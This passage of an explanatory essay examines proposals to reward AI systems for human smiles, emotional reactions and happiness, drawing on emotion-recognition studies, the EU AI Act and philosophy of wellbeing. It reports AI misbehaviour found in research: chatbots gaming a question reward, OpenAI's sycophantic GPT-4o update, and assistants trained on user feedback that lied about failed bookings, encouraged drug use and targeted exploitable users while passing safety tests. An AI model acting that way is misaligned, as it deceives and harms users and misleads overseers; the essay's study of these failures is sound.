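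Models estimated speakers' feelings much better when the speakers talked about things that mattered to them. A language model, gpt-oss-20B, rated the personal significance of each monologue from 1 to 5. Agreement between the same model's estimates of valence and the speakers' own ratings was 0.8 at level 5, 0.49 at level 4, and close to zero at levels 1 and 2. This is encouraging for Hibbard, because the events that matter most to people also affect their wellbeing most.

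The result needs some caution, though. The researchers checked only a tenth of the significance ratings by hand. They found almost no correlation between significance and valence, but significant monologues could still be more extreme in both directions. Very happy and very unhappy speakers are easier to tell apart than mildly pleased and mildly annoyed ones, which could explain some of the improvement.

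General models that accept images have the same difficulty. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts, over half with pictures, from the 123 people who wrote them. Those people labelled the emotions in their own posts. Six other people and five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then labelled screenshots of the same posts. The researchers compared the labels using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of chosen emotions that were correct) with recall (the share of correct emotions that were chosen).

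People of the same age group, gender and race as a post's writer scored 0.32, people who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28, and the models scored 0.40. The models beat the first group only on recall, by 0.50 to 0.29. Precision was 0.38 for both, so an emotion named by a model was no more likely to be right. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The writers chose the emotions they thought their posts expressed, which may not be everything they felt, so scores measured against their actual feelings might have been lower.

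The models generally agreed with one another more than the human labellers did, but they still missed much of what the writers reported feeling. This counts against Hibbard's plan to reward a recogniser for agreement.

### The required smile

In all of these studies, people had little to gain from making a particular expression. When people's smiles are scored, they have a reason to smile regardless of how they feel. The museum visitors who exaggerated their expressions because they thought a game-playing program was watching did so for fun, but employees may have more at stake.

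In 2009 the Keihin Electric Express Railway, in the Tokyo area, introduced smile checks for about 500 station staff. Employees looked into a camera at the start of the day, and Omron software scored their smiles from 0 to 100. If the score was low, the screen offered advice, such as lifting the corners of the mouth.

In July 2024 the supermarket chain Aeon began using a more elaborate system in 240 Japanese shops. It scores staff on more than 450 features, including facial expression, voice volume and the tone of greetings, and uses game elements to encourage them to raise their scores. Aeon said service attitude had improved by as much as 1.6 times during a three-month trial. If that figure comes from the system's own scores, it shows that people can learn to score higher, as one would expect from Goodhart's law.

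Neither company needs the smile to be sincere, since a customer may enjoy a friendly greeting either way. But if staff are happy half the time, and smile in 95% of both their happy and unhappy moments, then half of their smiles occur when they are happy. An observer who sees a smile therefore learns nothing about whether the employee is happy.

In *The Managed Heart* (1983), which drew on her research with flight attendants, the sociologist Arlie Hochschild used the term "emotional labour" for managing one's feelings and expressions as part of a job. In surface acting, workers display a feeling they don't have. In deep acting, they try to bring about the feeling itself, for instance by imagining an abusive passenger as a frightened child.

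Workers who do more surface acting tend to feel worse. Ute Hülsheger and Anna Schewe pooled 95 independent studies in a 2011 meta-analysis. Surface acting and the gap between felt and required emotion had correlations of 0.39 to 0.48 with signs of poor wellbeing, such as emotional exhaustion. Deep acting was only weakly related to these signs. Most such research compares workers at a single point in time, so exhaustion may also cause surface acting, because a tired person has to fake more smiles. Either causal direction is a problem for emotion recognition, because among people who must smile, those who fake more tend to be more exhausted.

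An employee's faked smile is a replica of a happy smile, made by a living person. Sensors that check for warmth and a pulse will accept it, and a recogniser that classifies it as a human smile is correct. A machine optimising for smiles therefore needs only some authority over people's pay to produce them, not molecular factories.

### The European ban

Since February 2025, the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the rules) give systems for therapy as an example of the exception.

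One reason the recitals give is that employers and schools have power over the people they monitor, so a wrong inference can do real damage. The recitals also express serious concern about the science, and list limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability among the main shortcomings. Barrett and colleagues had identified the same three shortcomings in the research five years earlier.

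The ban is narrower than it may sound. The Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as faces or voices, so it probably doesn't cover software that infers employees' moods from their emails. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, so a system may still warn a tired pilot. The definition also excludes software that only detects an obvious expression, such as a smile, unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. The law clearly forbids using a system to infer from a cashier's face whether she is happy, but it may let an employer use one to make her smile, since the employer could argue that a smile score measures only the position of her mouth.

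Outside work and education, the Act generally allows emotion recognition but classifies it as high-risk and requires whoever uses it to inform the people it observes. A machine like Hibbard's could therefore infer a teacher's feelings from her face at home if it met the Act's requirements, but not in her classroom.

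## Systems trained on people's emotional reactions

Researchers and companies train machines on people's reactions mainly because reactions are plentiful and take no extra effort to give. Someone who teaches a machine by demonstration or by pressing buttons has to stop and pay attention, but people scowl at robot vacuum cleaners without prompting. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) expect reactions to be harder to interpret than deliberate teaching, and less informative over the same length of time, but they still want machines to use them because people react anyway.

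Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, also argue that a machine motivated by the satisfaction people express would be less likely to act against human interests, which is close to what Hibbard claimed in 2001. In their example, a home assistant detects irritation in its owner's voice and learns not to repeat whatever caused it.

### Sketches that make people smile

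Jaques and colleagues tested the idea on Sketch RNN, a program that draws simple pictures of things like cats, crabs and rhinoceroses. It produces each sketch from a list of 128 numbers. In a pilot, seven people rated 30 sketches while software scored their facial expressions through a webcam. Ratings correlated positively with contentment (0.58) and amusement (0.55), and negatively with concentration (−0.58) and sadness (−0.41).

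The researchers then recorded the faces of 28 people looking at 334 sketches. One network learned to predict a viewer's expression from the 128 numbers used to generate each sketch. Another learned to change those numbers to improve the predicted expression.

In a double-blind test, the new sketches made viewers look significantly more amused and less sad than the originals did. Contentment and concentration also moved in the right direction, but not significantly. When other viewers chose between pairs, they preferred the new sketches 2,843 times and the originals 1,770 times. The program, which was rewarded for viewers' smiles, drew cats with large, smiling, whiskered faces, apparently because it had learned that people like them.

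The viewers' expressions were also misleading in ways that matter for Hibbard's proposal. One viewer beamed at a scribble. Others smiled at the idea of an AI that draws, or at their own face on the screen. The software may have read these smiles correctly, and the people may have been amused, but the training credited the drawing. This was a failure, with real people, of the last step in the chain, from the score to the reward. Viewers also tended to look sadder the more sketches they had already seen, so a sketch's score depended partly on when it appeared.

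### Chatbots rewarded for cheerful replies

A year later, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) moved from faces to text in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They collected 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 chatbots, and scored what the people typed. A chatbot earned reward when the user's words were positive or became more positive, when the user wrote more or stayed longer, and when the user laughed, measured by counting each "ha". It also earned reward for asking questions, because good listeners ask them. The researchers trained new chatbots on these exchanges and then put them online, where 90 paid workers talked to and rated them.

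Some of the chatbots exploited the question reward by asking a question in every turn and making every reply as long as the system allowed. Much of what they wrote was nonsense. This reward had never been linked to the user's wellbeing, because a chatbot could earn it with its own words, whatever the user felt.

The researchers got better results when they added a penalty for departing from the original model's language. Chatbots trained this way became polite, supportive and cheerful. The best one scored a total of 14.67 out of 35 across five qualities, compared with 11.91 for the best chatbot trained without the penalty.

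Compared with the original model, the penalised chatbots drew more positive reactions but not better quality ratings. One published conversation suggests why. The chatbot apologised for no reason, and the user kindly told it not to be sorry because it had done a good job. A program that scores sentiment will count this reply as a success. But as with a polite smile, the kind words may not have reflected happiness, since people can write them to a chatbot they don't think much of.

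The same study has the best evidence for the builders' claim that reactions carry information that ratings miss. The researchers trained each chatbot on a single reward. The one trained on users' sentiment scored 15.40 out of 35, while the one trained on their upvotes and downvotes scored 13.00. Jaques and colleagues think the votes did worse because they were too rare, even though the instructions asked people to vote. Laughter was also rare, and the chatbot trained on it scored only 12.98. This support is modest because the margins of error for sentiment and votes overlap slightly, and 15.40 out of 35 is still a poor score.

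### Smiles as a reason to explore

In *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019) wanted a simulated car to explore a maze, and thought that people's pleasure in discovering things might guide it. Five people drove through the maze for about 11 minutes each while a webcam recorded their smiles. A network learned to predict from the view ahead how likely a driver was to smile. The car then steered by combining this prediction with the output of another network that imitated a human driver.

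Compared with imitation alone, the average run lasted 51% longer and covered 46% more ground, and the car crashed 27 times instead of 38. The car covered slightly less ground per second, so it explored more because it stayed on the road longer. With an alternative reward modelled on the body's stress response, it crashed only 23 times but covered less ground.

This result shows that smiles can provide useful information. It doesn't test Hibbard's idea, because the researchers weren't trying to make anyone happy and nobody was in the car.

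### Faces that nobody asked for

In most earlier experiments with faces, people knew they were teaching the machine. Cui and colleagues told their participants only that their reactions were being recorded for research. Each of 17 people watched a simulated taxi, which gained 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. Participants' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care. A network then learned to estimate from a few moments of a person's face which of the three events had just happened.

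Inferring the objects' values from people's faces is difficult because people react late or wince in advance. Six of the researchers tried it themselves. They watched the faces alongside a version of the game that hid what the three objects were, then ranked the objects by value. Only one did significantly better than chance. The network also did better than chance on recordings not used in its training.

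In a live test, the taxi updated its estimate of which objects were valuable as ten new people watched it. It earned more than a randomly driven taxi in nine of the ten sessions. In seven, it ended up favouring values that lead to the best driving. A random driver is easy to beat, but the taxi learned only from the faces of people who had not been told to teach it.

The experiment worked partly because the researchers paid people according to the taxi's earnings, which gave them a reason to want it to drive well, and put each person in an isolated room with nothing else to react to. Cui and colleagues point out that real users are often busy with their own tasks, so a household robot would also have to work out whether a frown was a reaction to the robot. They also warn that people who know a robot adapts to their facial expressions may manipulate it, and that a company could secretly record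 people's reactions to political messages to make the messages more persuasive.

### A company built on the idea

Hume AI, which Alan Cowen founded in 2021, has come closest to selling a version of Hibbard's proposal. Its voice assistant, the Empathic Voice Interface, measures the tone of a user's voice and adjusts its own words and tone. When Hume launched the assistant in 2024, the company said the system learned from users' reactions by optimising for happiness and satisfaction.

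Hume has published blind comparisons in which people rated a later version of its assistant above OpenAI's GPT-4o for empathy and naturalness. These are the company's own tests, and they measure how the assistant comes across. To test the larger claim, independent researchers would have to compare assistants trained with and without the reaction signal, and ask users how they were doing some time later.

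In January 2026, WIRED reported that Google DeepMind was hiring Cowen and several of Hume's engineers under a licensing agreement. Hume continued under a new chief executive.

### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

Recording real people is slow, so some researchers now use a language model to simulate the user. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to comfort simulated users.

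Each simulated user has a personality, a detailed background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden wish. In one kind of scenario, the user wants advice. In another, the user wants somebody to listen. After each reply from the model in training, the simulated user works through how the reply made it feel, writes down its thoughts, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and answers. If $e_T$ is the score at the end of the conversation, the reward is

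$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

A conversation that ends with the user's score at 80 earns a reward of 0.8, even if the score was 20 halfway through. Wang and colleagues call the reward verifiable because the score follows from reasoning steps that depend on the user's profile and the conversation. Researchers can inspect these steps, but there is no actual feeling to check them against.

The best version of the trained model, which also had to think before each reply, changed as follows:

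| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users who want support | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Everyday chat with simulated users | 37.8 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics | 77.8 | 76.6 |
| Writing code | 26.7 | 28.0 |
| Following precise instructions | 70.4 | 68.6 |

The gain in the first row is very large, and the losses elsewhere are small. But the test resembled the training, because the simulated users in both came from the same framework and, by default, were played by the same language model, DeepSeek-V3. In everyday chat, which is further from the training, the model did much less well against competitors. It scored 79.2 to OpenAI o3's 62.7 at giving support, but 62.1 to o3's 83.0 at chatting.

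Wang and colleagues also built more reserved simulated users, which said less about their feelings and responded only to replies that met their actual goal. The trained model's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6 with these users. The ordinary simulated users often cheered up at general encouragement even when the reply missed what they wanted, so some of the reward was for warmth of any kind. Training on the reserved users instead made the model worse with both types of user, probably because it received too little positive feedback to learn from.

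The model also shifted from offering solutions to offering mostly praise and empathy, while advice stayed rare. This may suit someone who wants to be heard, but it may make someone with a tax deadline feel better without helping them meet it.

No real users took part in the main experiments. Simulated users supplied the reward and the benchmark scores, and a language model also graded qualities such as insight and depth of empathy. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the emotion score correlated strongly with established psychological measures. This makes the simulation more credible, but the correlation may not hold once a model is trained to raise the score. They also checked for one way of gaming the score and found that the model hadn't simply learned to write longer replies.

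*Echo-N1* (2025) describes a related system with two rewards, one for empathy and one for sounding human:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{empathy}} + R_{\text{humanlike}}$$

Language models trained as judges supply both scores. Because the formula adds them, a reply can make up for a lack of empathy by sounding more like a person. The reward for sounding like a person has no obvious connection to how the user is doing, though it may keep the system from writing like the early chatbots.

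### Five points for anger

Large companies have used people's reactions on a far greater scale, but usually as clicks. Users click to report a reaction or approval, so the companies don't need software to recognise an emotion.

Facebook added five emoji reactions to its "like" button in 2016: love, laughter, surprise, sadness and anger. In 2021, Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the Washington Post reported, based on internal documents, that starting in 2017 the formula that ranked posts in the news feed counted each emoji reaction, including anger, as five likes.

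Facebook reasoned that a strong reaction showed people were engaged. By 2019, its data scientists had confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. The company reduced the angry reaction's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. According to the documents, users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing and violent content, and their activity on Facebook did not fall.

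This failure happened with real people. When users reported that they were angry, Facebook's formula counted that negative emotion in a post's favour. The error was in how the formula rewarded the emotion, not in how the emotion was recognised. Changing one number largely removed the incentive, so the failure was unusually easy to repair, but the change took about three years. The documents don't measure whether anybody felt better afterwards.

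### The update that agreed with everyone

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the updated model flattered them and praised terrible ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered these ratings generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

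Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt reveals it. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) It studies training with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting behaviour. A simple case shows how a modest change in the reward can have a large effect. Suppose that the model can either agree with a false belief or correct it. If the starting model agrees with probability $p$, the fully trained one agrees with probability $p'$, where

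$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\Delta/\lambda}$$

$\Delta$ is how much more reward agreeing brings than correcting, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose correcting a false belief earns 1 point more than agreeing with it under the main reward, but 3 points less under the thumbs ratings. If the thumbs ratings make up 10% of the total reward, then $\Delta = -0.9 + 0.3 = -0.6$. With $p = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the trained model agrees with the false belief less than 1% of the time. If they make up 30%, then $\Delta = -0.7 + 0.9 = 0.2$, and the model agrees 23% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how adding a useful signal could make a model that had behaved well start agreeing with false beliefs.

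The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings recorded approval accurately enough. But real users' pleasure was not a reliable sign that their lives were going well, because a person can be delighted to hear that a bad plan is brilliant.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that larger models are more sycophantic, and attributes this to their greater skill at inferring what a user already believes. It also describes a subtler form, in which the model builds its argument around the user's view and leaves out the evidence against it. The model never says that it agrees, so a test for open agreement would miss this form.

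### Learning whom to mislead

Before OpenAI's update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already studied how far training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could change an assistant's behaviour, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They simulated the users, partly because it would have been unethical to expose real people to the resulting assistant. One language model played the assistant, and another judged how a user would rate its replies. The researchers trained the assistant on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

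The assistant started out with ordinary safety training and behaved well in most of the scenarios. Within a few rounds, it had learned to do harm in all four kinds of conversation:

- Users who were tempted by drugs, theft or violence approved of encouragement, so the assistant encouraged them.
- Users who wanted to book a ticket disliked hearing that the booking system had failed. The assistant told them that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
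- Users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, rated the conversation higher if they went ahead and enjoyed it. The assistant stopped mentioning the risks.
- Users with strong political opinions liked agreement, and the assistant agreed with even the most extreme ones.

Like the woman who hasn't opened the letter from the hospital, the user who wrongly believes that a ticket is booked doesn't know the facts, but here the assistant has an incentive to hide them. In the conversations about drugs, the user knows the facts and is pleased anyway. In both cases the user feels good without doing well, and recognising the user's mood more accurately wouldn't solve the problem.

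Williams and colleagues concede that few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging a relapse, so they made most of the simulated users sensible and a small minority easy to exploit. The background text contained hints about which kind each user was, for example by describing one person as dependent on the chatbot and another as independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the assistant learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the text didn't reveal that these users were gullible.

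Suppose that 98 out of 100 users reward honest advice and the other 2 reward encouragement. An assistant scores 98 points if it gives everyone honest advice, 2 if it gives everyone encouragement, and 100 if it can tell the users apart and give each the response they reward. Designers who inspect 50 conversations at random have about a 36% chance of seeing none of the exploitable users.

### Repairs that hid the problem

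Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety training into each round, but the assistant still learned most of the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up as much as three quarters of the data. They also used another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the assistant stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to steer people away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. This behaviour was harder for the filter to recognise as harmful.

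Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained assistant scored no differently from the original. Safety training improved the scores without removing the harmful behaviour in the conversations about drugs and violence, so a developer might have concluded that it had worked.

The researchers also let one trained assistant write out its reasoning before it answered. It almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, sometimes after misreading what the user had said. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it can't establish what the assistant was trying to do. Still, the result suggests that designers shouldn't be reassured when a system describes its plans in terms of human happiness.

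All of these results come from simulations, and the researchers acknowledge that the scenario in which users try something harmful and enjoy it was unrealistic. The main uncertainty is how often real people reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues with real evaluators, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead people about whether answers were correct, in lower-stakes tasks. Those models had no information about individual evaluators, so they could use only tricks that work on people in general, whereas a model with access to a user's history can adapt to that person.

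The harm also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The researchers couldn't test long-term manipulation, because training became unstable when they rewarded the assistant over conversations of up to ten steps.

### When the model can't see who wants flattery

An assistant can target people only if something in the conversation identifies them. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) examines what happens when nothing does, which is normal in empathetic training like Wang and colleagues', where the simulated user's wish is hidden from the assistant. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user feels blameless and wants the other person to agree. In another 66, the user wants help reflecting on what happened, and in 66 more, the user wants a critical look at the problem.

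If the model can't tell these users apart, it does best with a compromise that satisfies them on average. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* finds that the model compromises by requiring less justification before it endorses anyone's conduct, though it can still distinguish people who were at fault in a quarrel from people who weren't.

Suppose a model rates how far each person was in the right, from 0 to 10, and endorses anyone who gets at least 6. It gives 9 to a woman who missed her brother's wedding because of an accident, and 4 to a man who missed it because he was playing golf. After training, it still gives her 9 and him 4, but it now endorses anyone above 3, so it tells both of them that they did nothing wrong.

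This is Yudkowsky's distinction between telling things apart and putting them in the right category. The model's ability to tell who is at fault hasn't changed, so testing that ability would reveal no problem. If the man would be better off apologising to his brother, the failure is that his satisfaction doesn't match his wellbeing.

The same experiments also produced the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found, but only under different conditions. Hiding users' traits from the model may therefore stop it from singling out the most vulnerable people but still leave it too lenient with everyone.

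## Is feeling good the same as faring well?

A man who skipped his brother's wedding to play golf may feel better after a chatbot tells him he did nothing wrong. Whether he is also better off depends on whether there is more to wellbeing than feeling good. We would still have to answer that question even if a machine could read feelings perfectly and improve them at will.

### Three accounts of a good life

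Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean what is good for a person in itself, rather than as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes three kinds of theory: hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain, so friendship and knowledge improve a life only by making it more pleasant. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration. By this measure, a faint pleasure can outweigh an intense one if it lasts long enough. A human life of 80 years at 5 units of pleasure a year adds up to 400 units, and an oyster that gets 0.001 units a year would pass that total after 400,000 years. Many people would still choose the human life, however long the oyster lived. John Stuart Mill answered that some pleasures, such as reading Shakespeare, are better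 in kind. His critics reply that if something other than pleasantness makes these pleasures better, Mill has given up hedonism.

According to desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. What they want has to actually happen, and feeling satisfied isn't enough. A mother who wants her son to be safe, and wrongly believes that he is, feels satisfied but is no better off with respect to that desire.

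Objective list theories count certain things as good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Patrick Butlin (2021) writes that the usual candidates include pleasure, aesthetic experience, friendship, virtue, and what he calls perfectionist goods, such as knowledge, achievement and the development of one's abilities.

Imagine that a machine keeps a man permanently on a euphoric drug. He is healthy and content, and never wants to leave his chair. Before the drug, he wanted to see his daughter grow up and to learn the cello.

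| Account | Is he faring well? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Yes | He feels great pleasure and no pain |
| Satisfied desire | It depends which desires count | His old desires go unmet, but he may no longer have them |
| Objective list | Only in part | He has pleasure, but no friendship, knowledge or achievement |

Desire theories have their own problem with this case, because the drug may have left the man wanting nothing except the drug, in which case he has everything he wants. A desire theorist who thinks the man's life is going badly has to give weight to the desires he had before taking the drug, much as Hibbard did when he let present-day people rate the future.

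If hedonism is right, the drugged population in Yudkowsky's scenarios isn't a failure, provided that the pleasure is real and lasts. The three accounts seldom conflict this sharply in ordinary life. Curing a toothache relieves pain, satisfies a desire and lets the patient go back to seeing friends. The sharp conflicts arise in extreme cases, which a machine that searches hard for a high score is likely to produce.

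### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism is a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. A machine can give you any experience you like. While connected, you seem to write a great poem or to love someone who loves you back, and it all feels real. In 1974 Nozick offered this for two years at a time. In a 1989 version the choice is for life, and you forget having made it. Friendly beings from another galaxy run the machines and offer them to everybody, so nobody has to stay outside to help others. (Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gets rid of moral duties more simply, by asking readers to imagine that they are the last person alive.)

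The machine is a harder test for hedonism than the drug. Someone might pity the drugged man because his life seems dull, but the machine can supply as much variety, effort and suspense as its user wants.

If feelings were all that mattered, you would be better off connected to a machine that simulated a more pleasant life, yet most people recoil from the idea. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* presents an inference to the best explanation as the most convincing form of the argument: many people care about contact with reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that such contact is good for them. Hedonists can therefore respond by offering a better explanation of why people refuse to connect.

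Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put the 1974 version to 79 people, and 84% refused to plug in. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick’s experience machine*, used a shorter version, which 71% refused. But about a third of Weijers's refusers ignored some part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 9% disliked coming out every two years, which is a hedonistic reason. Hindriks and Douven also offered people a pill instead of a machine, and people were more willing to take it. Some of the aversion may therefore be to the machinery, and that aversion wouldn't apply to a drug in the water supply.

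Felipe de Brigard's reply to the experience machine argument, *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), reverses the story. He told students they were already in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave.

According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% of students chose to leave when they knew nothing about their real life, 13% when it was in a maximum security prison, and 50% when it was as a millionaire artist in Monaco. Each group had 24 students, so the difference between 54% and 50% is one person.

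De Brigard concludes that people prefer whatever life they already have, so refusing Nozick's experience machine isn't evidence that they value reality. People probably do favour the familiar, but that can't explain why 13 of the 24 students who were told nothing about their real life chose it over the only life they knew. Some may have been curious about their real life, and others may have cared that it was real.

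Weijers tried to write a version with fewer such biases, in which people advise a man called Boris. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* reports that 54.5% of 82 people said Boris should choose the machine. This undermines the claim that almost everybody puts reality above pleasure. It doesn't establish hedonism, since nearly half chose reality for him, and a majority opinion can't settle what is good for him. The near-even split is a problem for a machine that acts on everyone because, on a desire theory, connecting the whole population would benefit the people who want it and harm the rest.

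### Feeling, memory and satisfaction

Someone who accepts that happiness is what matters still has to choose which kind to measure. Momentary feeling is how pleasant life is right now, remembered feeling is how pleasant a period seems afterwards, and life satisfaction is a person's judgement of their whole life by their own standards.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman found that people tend to judge a past episode by its most intense moment and its end, rather than by the average of its moments, and give little weight to how long it lasted. The invented example below uses a crude version of this rule, averaging a year's best quarter and its last quarter.

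Anna has an easy job and good company, until a dispute with her landlord spoils the autumn. She had meant to change careers but hasn't. Beth spends most of the year exhausted by her training as a midwife, and then qualifies.

| Measure, from 0 to 10 | Anna | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in each quarter | 7, 7, 7, 3 | 4, 4, 3, 9 |
| Average momentary feeling | 6 | 5 |
| Remembered feeling | 5 | 9 |
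| Satisfaction with the year | 5 | 8 |

Anna had the better year by momentary feeling, but Beth had the better year by memory and satisfaction. Those two measures can also diverge. If Beth had failed her course and then gone on a wonderful holiday, she might remember the year just as warmly but be much less satisfied with it.

A machine would act differently depending on which measure it used. A camera records momentary expressions at best, so a machine that relied on one would advise Beth against midwifery. A machine that maximised remembered feeling could neglect her for nine months and then make her autumn very enjoyable. One that maximised satisfaction could either help her to qualify or persuade her to expect less.

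### Hibbard's definition of happiness

Hibbard chose long-term life satisfaction over immediate pleasure in his 2005 paper, drawing on what he calls Frankl's paradox of hedonism, after the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl. The paradox is that people who strive for immediate pleasure don't find happiness, while people with a purpose outside their own pleasure do. Hibbard attributes this to pleasure-seekers giving too much weight to early rewards and misjudging what will make them happy later. A machine with a long horizon and an accurate model of people should avoid both mistakes.

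But Frankl's paradox concerns people who have to find happiness by living. A machine that can act directly on the brain could produce happiness another way, and the paradox is no reason for it to avoid doing so.

In June 2006, Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, predicted that Hibbard's machine would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. When Hibbard referred him to the 2005 paper, Powell answered that the machine could switch on the "satisfaction centers" instead.

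Hibbard replied on 8 June that most people wouldn't recognise this as life satisfaction. They recognise it in people who are physically and socially active and who have love, meaningful work and intelligent conversation, and he said the machine would too. He had also pointed out that Powell would clearly never switch on anyone's pleasure centres, and asked why a machine that understood people equally well would do so. Powell explained that he cares about what people say they want, whereas the machine's only goal is to make them happy. Hibbard answered that what people say is an important part of how they express their emotions, and that they also express them through their whole way of living.

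This rules out the switched-on brain, but only by changing the target to whether somebody's life looks satisfying to other people. That is close to an objective list that the machine has learned from onlookers. Take a hermit who has no job and no company and would rate his own life at 9. The onlookers' recogniser may give him a 3, and the machine may then push him into company. Hibbard had chosen happiness partly so that people could judge their own lives. But if we accept the hermit's own rating, we must also accept the 10 that the man with the stimulated brain will give. Hibbard's later move to learned values offers a way out, because it lets people judge such an operation before the machine performs it.

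### Leaving out one component

Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to search for a single right measure. In *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011; shorter version published as *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*), he argues that a good outcome is far more complicated than the short phrases people use for it. In an earlier essay, *Value is Fragile* (on Read the Sequences), he explains why leaving out one component could ruin the result.

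One of his examples is a mind that has a nearly complete specification of which feelings people enjoy, but not the idea that those feelings should be about something real. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. He also imagines the reverse, a system that makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody is there to enjoy them.

Whether an omission is fatal depends on how the components combine. Let $p$ be pleasure and $c$ contact with reality, and give a machine 10 units of effort to divide between them:

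| What the machine cares about | $p$ | $c$ | Value if the two multiply | Value if they add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally | 5 | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| Both, with pleasure weighted 60 to 40 | 6 | 4 | 24 | 10 |
| Pleasure alone | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If the components multiply, leaving one out reduces the total value to zero, while getting the weights slightly wrong reduces it by only 4%. If they add, leaving one out loses nothing in this example. Yudkowsky claims that more than one component of human value multiplies in this way, and allows that others don't. He supports this with examples rather than a proof. A committed hedonist would reject his example about false discoveries, which is a version of the experience machine, and people's answers about Boris suggest that many others would hesitate over it.

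*Complexity of value* also argues that a system that learns to find the truth in many areas can pick up general methods that work in new ones. If value has no similarly simple core, a system that acts well in three familiar situations may still act badly in a fourth. It would then be risky to assume that a machine that behaves well in ordinary homes will still do so once it can redesign people.

A narrow target isn't necessarily hard to hit, though. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim for flight. By analogy, people who aim for the whole of human value might reach it. The analogy gives Hibbard only limited support, because engineers can see whether a plane flies, and a machine that aims for one component of human value isn't aiming for the whole.

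### From smiles to "true happiness"

People who defend a happiness-maximising machine often change what it should maximise when somebody objects. In *Happiness maximizer*, Yudkowsky outlines the usual sequence, from smiley faces to pleasure, happiness, "true happiness", and finally "do what I mean". Each change makes it less convincing to describe the proposal as "just" maximising something.

| Target | What a machine could measure | How it could still go wrong |
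|---|---|---|
| Smiles | Movements of the face | An employer pays for them |
| Pleasure | Reports and bodily signals, all of them indirect | A drug produces it |
| Life satisfaction | People's answers about their lives | The machine lowers their expectations |
| "True happiness" | Some of the facts that the happiness depends on | Somebody has to decide which facts matter |
| What people mean | Their judgements of possible outcomes | They misjudge an outcome they have never seen |

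People usually use "true happiness" to mean happiness that doesn't rest on a mistake or on tampering. A machine can measure part of this, such as whether a woman's friends exist and whether she has opened the letter from the hospital. It can't measure how much pleasure she should give up to know what the letter says. Better sensors wouldn't change this, so the machine has to rely on people's judgements, which differ.

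### Would a life high in reward be good?

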